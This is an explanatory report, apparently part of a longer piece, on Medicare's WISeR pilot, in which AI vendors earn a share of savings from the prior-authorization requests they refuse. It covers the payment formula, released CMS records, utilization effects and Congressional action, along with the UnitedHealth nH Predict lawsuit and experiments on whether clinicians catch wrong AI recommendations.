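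In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised reviews by clinicians and did not get them. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging in court a price filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objected that the request came more than a year after the deadline. It also cited a Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had never disclosed to the regulator. The company's amended answer of September 4 includes the defense.

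The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth allegedly denied because of nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) says the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Clemens, Perry and another plaintiff, William Hull, were alive when their lawyers filed the amended complaint in April 2024. By September 2026 all three had died, and their estates had taken over their claims.

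## Medicare's WISeR pilot: paying companies to review treatment requests

In the WISeR pilot, which began in traditional Medicare in January 2026, companies review treatment requests for CMS. When they turn a request down, CMS pays them a share of what it expects to save. An insurer like UnitedHealth also saves money when it refuses care, but its reviewers don't necessarily earn more for each refusal.

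CMS plans to run the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in six states until the end of 2031. According to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, Cohere Health reviews requests in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

The companies' software checks whether a patient's medical records meet Medicare's existing coverage rules. A request can fail that check because the treatment is unsuitable or because a document is missing. Unlike nH Predict, the software is not supposed to forecast anything about the patient.

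### What the pilot covers

Most of the services are planned treatments for pain, such as steroid injections into the spine, fusion of neck vertebrae, and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The list also includes several implanted nerve stimulators, incontinence devices, impotence treatment, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. CMS left out emergency care and services that only hospital inpatients receive.

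Published counts of the services under review range from 12 to 41. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* gives the usual figure of 13. Virtix Health lists 12 for Washington, where the pilot doesn't cover skin substitutes because the state has no active Medicare coverage policy for them. The USC Schaeffer Center counts 14, perhaps because CMS lists two policies on skin substitutes. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests Algorithms to Streamline Prior Authorization* gave 17 before the launch, when the plan still included deep brain stimulation and an operation for narrowing of the spine, both of which CMS later postponed. A study of the pilot's effects counts 41, apparently by dividing the same categories into narrower procedures.

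KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) found that about 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of these services in 2024, or roughly 3 percent of those in traditional Medicare there. Nationally, skin substitutes accounted for 83 percent of spending on the services, but only 9 percent of the patients received them. Most of the patients whose requests the companies review therefore want pain treatments, on which spending barely grew. Spending on skin substitutes grew 20-fold in five years, mainly because the average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Prior authorization doesn't change prices, but CMS separately cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide from January 2026 and expects that to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 percent.

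### CMS's case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little benefit or more risk than benefit. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, said WISeR's purpose was to give patients the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you."

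CMS has some evidence that prior authorization reduces spending without obvious harm. After CMS began requiring it for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatments, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for routine ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Medicare Advantage members, who face far more of these reviews, receive 9.2 percent fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare.

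This evidence supports prior authorization in general more than it supports WISeR. CMS describes paying reviewers a share of savings as a novel approach, so results from its earlier programs don't show what happens when reviewers are paid this way. CMS also calls the evidence on AI in this area "nascent." The July 2025 notice that set up the pilot relied partly on what Medicare Advantage plans had told CMS about their own systems (CMS, 2025). Some plans reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria.

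### From request to decision

A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, either directly or through the regional contractor that pays Medicare claims. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, updated May 2026), the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days and comes with a tracking number to put on the bill.

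A doctor can treat a patient and bill Medicare without asking for approval first, but Medicare then holds the payment while the company reviews the case. The doctor has 45 days to supply the records and loses the payment if they don't arrive.

Software can help approve a request, but a clinician must sign off on any refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that this reviewer must have relevant expertise. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

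Appealing is harder because a refused request does not carry a right of appeal. The doctor must first provide the treatment, bill for it and wait for Medicare to deny the claim. The doctor must also warn the patient before the treatment that Medicare may not pay. According to KFF, the average bill to Medicare for a visit to implant a nerve stimulator was $17,200, and few patients or clinics are likely to risk that much for the chance to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients can appeal before treatment.

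A company can exempt doctors from the reviews if they submit at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent of them approved. CMS planned the first exemptions for July 2026, but in August Innovaccer was still preparing to start them in Ohio in early 2027.

### What a company earns from a refusal

For each refused request that qualifies, CMS calculates

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

where *B* is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state for a visit that included the service. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since CMS doesn't want to pay for savings it was making anyway. The multiplier *q* depends on the company's quality score, which covers the speed and accuracy of its decisions. The company gets nothing for an approval.

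The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained CMS's Data Reporting Guide for the companies by suing the agency. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that under this guide low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. This means 5 to 10 percent of the payment, rather than 5 to 10 percentage points off the company's 25 percent share, because the participant guide applies the quality multiplier after the 25 percent rate. The table shows both readings for a service with a benchmark of $1,000 and no discount.

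| Company's quality score | Multiplier | Actual payment | Payment if the cut were in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $250.00 | $250 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $237.50 | $200 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $225.00 | $150 |

The cut is therefore relative to the payment, and the worst possible score costs the company $25 on a $250 payment. If Medicare had already been denying 10 percent of claims for the service, the company would receive $225 with the best score and $202.50 with the worst. The May 2026 guide sets the companies' share at 25 percent. EFF had earlier put it at up to 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

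A company could make up for the quality penalty by refusing more requests. If its score fell from the top band to the bottom, it would need only about 11 percent more paid refusals to earn as much as before (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

Other rules make unjustified refusals less profitable. The company loses the payment if it approves a resubmission sent within 120 days or if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and CMS can take back money it has already paid. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company earns only one payment per patient for a given service and pays for the review of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. These penalties could be much larger than the 10 percent cut, but they depend on CMS finding the errors and choosing to act.

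Most of the other safeguards depend on the doctor persisting after a refusal. If the doctor persists, a company that wrongly refused the request will probably pay for several reviews and earn nothing. If the doctor gives up after the first refusal, the company is paid unless an audit leads CMS to withhold the payment. The company also appears to keep the payment if the doctor submits a new request after the 120 days and gets it approved, even though the refusal only delayed Medicare's expense.

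The formula also counts the whole average cost of a refused service as savings, without subtracting the cost of any care the patient gets instead. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one patient had already gone to the hospital for more expensive care by the time approval for a back procedure arrived.

### What the released records show

EFF published about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September 2026. Cohen reports that companies missed the three-day deadline for many requests in the first months, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

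A high refusal rate could mean that Virtix was too strict or that doctors in Washington were requesting many treatments that Medicare doesn't cover. It could also result from paperwork problems, because a company may refuse a request that has technical errors or missing documents. The counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. It blamed changing requirements and a lack of time for testing, and wrote that because CMS would not delay the start, "auto-affirming is the only path available." Under the payment formula, it would earn nothing from these approvals.

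Patients in Ohio still waited. In a March 2026 survey, one provider described cases that had gone more than a month and a half without a tracking number, which led to canceled surgeries. Another said three patients with painful spinal fractures had cried because they had heard nothing. If Innovaccer was still approving everything at that point, these delays had nothing to do with whether the patients qualified.

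In October, EFF released a second set of records, including letters from CMS to four of the companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters and the companies' replies.

| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, February 6 | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog |
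| Innovaccer, February 20 | Its website for requests was still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the release |
| Zyter, February 27 | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | It had joined about a month late, the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review, and it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix, March 17 | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

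CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. These letters show that the agency was monitoring the companies and noticed serious problems within weeks. But, as Hanson points out, they don't establish that anyone lost needed care. Most of the complaints are about late or missing letters, which CMS can count without examining a patient's records. Only the complaint about Virtix's denial patterns is about the decisions themselves.

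In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, respondents reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that doctors used to complete in about two weeks. The hospitals have an interest in fewer reviews, but CMS's own records also show long delays.

Innovaccer later began refusing some requests. In an August presentation, Innovaccer and Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), the company said it had logged 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22 percent, often because the service or the doctor was outside the pilot, and was waiting for records on about 15 percent. It also said it was approving about 80 percent, which can only mean 80 percent of the cases it had decided, and that implies roughly 5,700 refusals. The company said volume was substantially higher than projected and that it was receiving 80 to 100 calls and messages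 each weekday, mostly about the status of a request.

Ohio's 80 percent approval rate and Washington's rate of below 50 percent are hard to compare because they come from different months and different mixes of requests. CMS could test the companies' consistency by sending all six the same sample of records. Each company uses its own software, but decisions are supposed to depend more on the coverage rules than on which company applies them.

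### What is known about the software and the reviewers

There appear to be no published accuracy figures for any of the companies' AI tools. EFF asked CMS for tests of accuracy, bias and invented information, and Cohen says little is still known about the systems after the September release. CMS says it audits decisions for accuracy, but audits of final decisions don't separate the software's mistakes from the reviewers'.

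Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, has said the most about how one of the tools works. According to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026), Friese said Humata's software can approve a request but never refuse one. He and CMS declined to disclose the software's logic. Friese later told KFF Health News that the software gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval.

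That figure means that 12 percent of the requests that deserve approval don't get it immediately and need another step. It isn't an accuracy rate, because it doesn't measure how often the software approves requests it shouldn't, or how often clinicians refuse requests they should approve.

If software can approve requests but not refuse them, software alone cannot deny a patient treatment. But, as with referrals at naviHealth, a refusal could seem more reasonable because the case has reached a clinician. Researchers have tested in other settings whether clinicians catch mistakes under such conditions.

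Some doctors suspect that AI has caused wrong refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. Software that extracts facts from records or a hurried person could have made these errors, and nobody has published the files that would show which did. Friese had not heard of Humata's software inventing information. If a clinician reviewed these requests, as CMS requires, the clinician missed errors that were plain from the record.

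It is also unknown how long the clinicians spend on each case. CMS's guide sets no minimum time and no limit on a clinician's caseload, while the quality score rewards fast decisions. Staffing records would help estimate the time roughly. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 refusals would take 5,000 hours, or about ten clinicians working full time for three months. At two minutes each, they would take one or two clinicians over the same period.

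### What happened to the number of treatments

The best evidence so far on the pilot's effects is a research letter in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, dated October 26, 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a large collection of electronic health records, to count the targeted procedures in 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026. They compared the change in the six pilot states with the change elsewhere, which should remove the effect of any national trend.

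*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer epidural steroid injections than the trend elsewhere would predict, and that use of the other targeted services was nearly 20 percent lower. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the changes before statistical adjustment. The last column divides the figure for the pilot states by the figure for the other states. Injections fell to 93 percent of their earlier level in the pilot states and rose to 114 percent elsewhere, so their ratio is 0.93/1.14, or about 0.82.

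| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Services planned for the pilot but not included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

CMS left out some services that it had planned to include. If something other than the new reviews had reduced treatment in these states, such as a shortage of pain specialists, use of those services would probably have fallen too. The difference in their use was small and not statistically significant, so the reviews probably caused most of the decline in the targeted services.

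The effect on people in traditional Medicare may be larger, because the counts include patients with other insurance, whose doctors didn't need WISeR approval. If half the injections had gone to such patients and their treatment had not changed, a 15 percent fall overall would mean a 30 percent fall among the patients the pilot covers.

The effect shrank in the second three months. Some patients may have received delayed injections once backlogs cleared, and doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see in the records. Barnett said doctors seemed to be adapting quickly, and wondered whether the extra work would be justified if it barely changed who gets care.

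The study doesn't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful. It counted procedures but didn't record how much pain patients were in, whether they met Medicare's criteria or what happened to them afterward. A 15 percent drop could consist entirely of useless injections, entirely of helpful ones, or a mix of both. To find out, researchers could have independent doctors review the records of patients who went without treatment and then track those patients' pain, falls, opioid use and hospital visits.

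The fall also includes treatments that doctors never requested. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours each way for an epidural every three months. After the pilot began, Curry needed an extra trip before getting the injection, then skipped a third visit that the clinic wanted just to fill out a form. If patients like Curry give up, or doctors stop offering a treatment because of the paperwork, there is no refusal for a clinician to check or anyone to appeal. CMS doesn't pay the companies for requests that are never made, but it would still save the cost of the treatment.

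### The dispute in Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect (reprinted in Congressional Record, 2026). The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed because the pilot imposes new requirements on doctors and "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from Medicare's regional contractors to the companies. The contractors still formally pay or deny each claim, but they have to follow the companies' decisions.

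GAO's finding allowed senators to seek a vote on repealing the pilot through a special procedure for reviewing agency rules, but it did not stop the pilot. On July 16, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's repeal resolution. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines.

Opposition in the House has been less partisan. The Republican-led Appropriations Committee has voted twice to block funding for the pilot. It approved the first ban in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the spending law it passed in early 2026. The committee approved the second in June as part of a bill that then stalled. Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running.

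CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 discussed including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Waiting several weeks for these could be far more dangerous than waiting for a back injection. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS center that runs the pilot, told KFF Health News in 2026 that the agency was not considering any changes to the list of services.

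In early December 2026 the pilot was still operating in all six states. The stopgap law expires on December 11, so opponents could try to add a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats, who have led the repeal attempts, take control of both chambers on January 3.

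## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

CMS requires a clinician to sign off on every refusal in the WISeR pilot, and UnitedHealth says only physicians deny coverage. Neither has published how often these clinicians notice a wrong recommendation. Researchers have studied this in other settings by showing clinicians good and bad advice and recording how they respond.

### How to score a reviewer

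Suppose software gives the right advice in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation catches none of the 10 errors. The reviewer's 90 percent accuracy may look respectable, but it is no better than the software's accuracy without review.

Counting overrides doesn't measure whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 10 may have rejected all 10 errors, which gives 100 right decisions. Another reviewer who overrides 10 may have rejected correct recommendations and accepted every error, which gives 80. To tell them apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong and score decisions on correct and wrong recommendations separately.

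Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision. Then

share of right decisions after review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose the software is right with probability *p*, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong recommendations but wrongly changes a fraction *f* of its correct ones. Review does better than the software alone only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. When the software is right 90 percent of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *f*. For example, a reviewer who corrects 8 of 10 errors but wrongly changes 10 of 90 correct recommendations leaves 88 right decisions, two fewer than without review. When the software is right 99 percent of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *f*.

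This formula gives every mistake the same weight. If a missed error could kill someone and a needless override leads only to an extra phone call, a reviewer who is quick to doubt recommendations may be worth having even if fewer decisions are right overall.

Measuring the catch rate *c* precisely requires many wrong recommendations. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 44 to 97 percent. Experimenters therefore often make the advice wrong in a third or even half of cases.

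### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). The clinicians handled five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation labeled as coming from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

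Clinicians averaged 0.357 points without advice. Their average fell to 0.299 (95 percent confidence interval 0.275 to 0.322) with wrong advice and rose to 0.384 (0.365 to 0.403) with right advice, though the rise could be due to chance. Overall, clinicians who saw the recommendations averaged 0.356, about the same as without advice, while accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Some clinicians may have disagreed with the five specialists about which drug was best.

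Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They often have no agreed right answer to check against. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each. AI suggestions shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 milliliters an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. Adding an explanation made little difference, and doctors who rated the explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely.

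In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while making decisions about four past patients. The clinicians agreed with the AI in about 42 percent of decisions, compared with 33 percent when they could not see its advice. Seven never let the advice influence them, and two always accepted at least part of it. Half chose which parts to follow, for example by giving fluids now and saving the recommended vasopressor for later. Eleven said they would want bedside information that the software did not have, such as an ultrasound scan.

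Both sepsis studies show how much advice changes doctors' decisions, but not whether it improves them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, could measure improvement because they studied diagnoses. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 states reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see AI predictions with or without explanations.

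Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023). Explaining the biased model's predictions did not restore accuracy, even though the explanations openly showed the model relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

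Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

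### Doctors shown faulty language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered its original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

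About 70 percent of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers who did not know which advice a doctor had seen scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9 percent in the error-free group and 73.3 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only three of the second group's six cases, so if those doctors did as well as the error-free group on the other three, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on the cases where they occurred.

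The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. But the doctors still missed some of the AI's errors, even though they had learned to question AI output and didn't have to use it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' answers with and without advice. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After answering, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them, and could change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model.

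Physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table separates the questions CORA answered correctly from those it got wrong, using the paper's counts.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

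When CORA was wrong, seeing its answer made physicians less accurate. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because physicians and software worked well together on average.

Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. In 48 cases, CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was correct. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citations supported it.

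### When doctors reject correct advice

By the same counts, CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers than they did by using their own judgment. They abandoned 17 correct answers when CORA was wrong, but kept 61 wrong answers after seeing CORA's correct ones.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar problem in a randomized trial with 50 US physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 percent for physicians who could use a language model and 74 percent for those with conventional resources only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

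In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested doctors in more realistic conditions. They had 38 intensive care doctors treat six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed doses, saw what looked like AI advice, and could then change the prescription. The researchers had written the advice, with four safe recommendations and two dangerous ones that gave extreme doses.

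The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the dangerous recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 75 to 91) and 29 percent of the safe ones (21 to 37) if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's summary compares the 29 percent with a higher figure for dangerous recommendations, 92 percent, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

If 90 of 100 recommendations were safe, doctors with these rates would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 26 of the 90 safe ones. About three-quarters of the recommendations they stopped would therefore be safe. In intensive care this may be harmless, because the doctor's own dose may be just as safe. But an insurer's reviewer who wrongly rejects a recommendation to approve treatment leaves the patient without coverage for it.

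The 83 percent catch rate is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that their strict definition of an unsafe dose may have inflated it. Subtler errors would probably be harder to catch. The doctors were also under no time pressure and knew that the tool was untested in practice.

### Doctors who improved on poor advice

Doctors can also benefit from bad advice without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions, but not for patients with many abnormal results or widely differing treatment options. A tool's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in the cases where doctors most want help.

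The researchers then chose six complex cases and recruited 228 US critical care physicians, who each made decisions on four to six of the cases. Five specialists had already rated every available treatment without seeing the AI's advice. Each physician handled one case without advice and the others with one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random.

| Advice shown | Share of decisions that were optimal | Expected share if doctors always followed the advice |
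|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid. They did better than unaided doctors too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*P* = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't show that poor advice is better than none.

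When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a treatment one step away from it, such as by accepting the fluid plan but changing the vasopressor plan. These choices were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. A few participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt "like someone else was watching over me."

The same group also showed signs of automation bias. Doctors chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8 percent of decisions when they could see the recommendation, compared with 8.0 percent when they could not. The increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good. Some doctors adapted the bad advice, and others accepted it unchanged.

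The doctors were mostly experienced specialists, yet without the software's help they chose an optimal treatment less than half the time on hard cases. In such cases, a doctor's independent opinion is not a reliable standard for deciding whether the software is wrong.

### Attempts to improve checking

Explaining the recommendations, the most obvious remedy, has worked poorly in experiments. In the antidepressant experiment, wrong advice lowered the average score most, to 0.262, when it came with a list of the patient characteristics behind it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further improvement. In the mock intensive care ward, eye-tracking glasses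 showed that doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe.

Warning doctors about a particular case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*) tested such warnings in a randomized trial of 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

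This trial is the best direct evidence that a remedy works, although the true gain could be small. It tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. Deliberate errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If several models make the same mistake on their own, the light could be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

Some experts recommend that clinicians commit to a decision before they see the advice. Both Chanda's and Festor's teams required this, but neither compared it with showing the advice first, so they can't tell whether it helped. It wasn't enough to prevent mistakes in the dermatology study, where physicians who had already recorded the right answer gave it up in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Committing first does let an auditor see which decisions clinicians changed after seeing the advice.

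The sepsis researchers had expected lists of options to encourage independent thinking, but doctors with those lists also did no better than unaided doctors. Conflicting options with similar ratings frustrated some doctors, and many of those shown what to avoid would have preferred to see what to do.

The evidence on training is mixed. Everyone in Qazi's two trials had been trained, so the trials can't show how untrained doctors would have done. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help trained doctors more than untrained ones, but better average performance doesn't prove that doctors catch more errors. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for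 those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity also scored slightly lower, so the more skeptical clinicians did not show better judgment.

A second doctor could catch dangerous recommendations that the first one misses. In the mock ward, doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience wanted a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for more experienced doctors. Counting those requests raised the share of dangerous recommendations that doctors stopped or escalated from 83 to 92 percent. But no second doctor reviewed the cases, and the more experienced doctors stopped only 83 percent of the dangerous recommendations. Two doctors who see the same persuasive recommendation may also make the same mistake.

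### What the experiments leave out

Most of these studies used written cases, which leave out much of what a doctor would notice at the bedside, so they may underestimate how well clinicians catch errors in hospitals. They could also overestimate it, because participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and a tired doctor at the end of a shift may be less careful.

The high error rates could also make participants more suspicious than they would be in practice. A clinician who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may barely read the next one. The mammography experiment imitated this on a very small scale by starting with ten correct suggestions.

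Several of the trials were small, so their effects could be much larger or smaller in another group of doctors. The software has also changed. Experiments before 2024 mostly used simulated advice or older prediction models, and the newest language model in the later trials was ChatGPT-5.1. Better models should make fewer errors, but the trials don't show whether the remaining errors will be easier or harder for doctors to spot.

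None of these experiments put participants under financial pressure. The antidepressant researchers gave each clinician a $20 gift card and the 2026 sepsis researchers offered $75, and neither payment depended on what participants decided. In the mock ward, the researcher playing the nurse sometimes tried to talk doctors out of their decisions and succeeded only 5 percent of the time. But the simulated nurse had no power over the doctors' pay, workload or jobs, unlike an insurer that employs its reviewers.

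### Insurers' reviewers and rationing decisions

No published experiment appears to test whether insurers' physician reviewers catch wrong recommendations. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) says that evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance is scarce. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that insurers have not disclosed how long people spend on the files they deny.

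Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary will give reviewers a fixed idea of the right answer before they read the records. The dermatology study makes that worry more credible, since participants found wrong answers hardest to resist when the evidence seemed to support them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. To check a two-paragraph summary of a 300-page file, a reviewer has to go back to the file, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

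Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. A medical professional would assess the more complex requests without seeing an AI-generated summary or recommendation to deny. This would remove the source of the bias instead of asking reviewers to resist it, but it would also save insurers less time.

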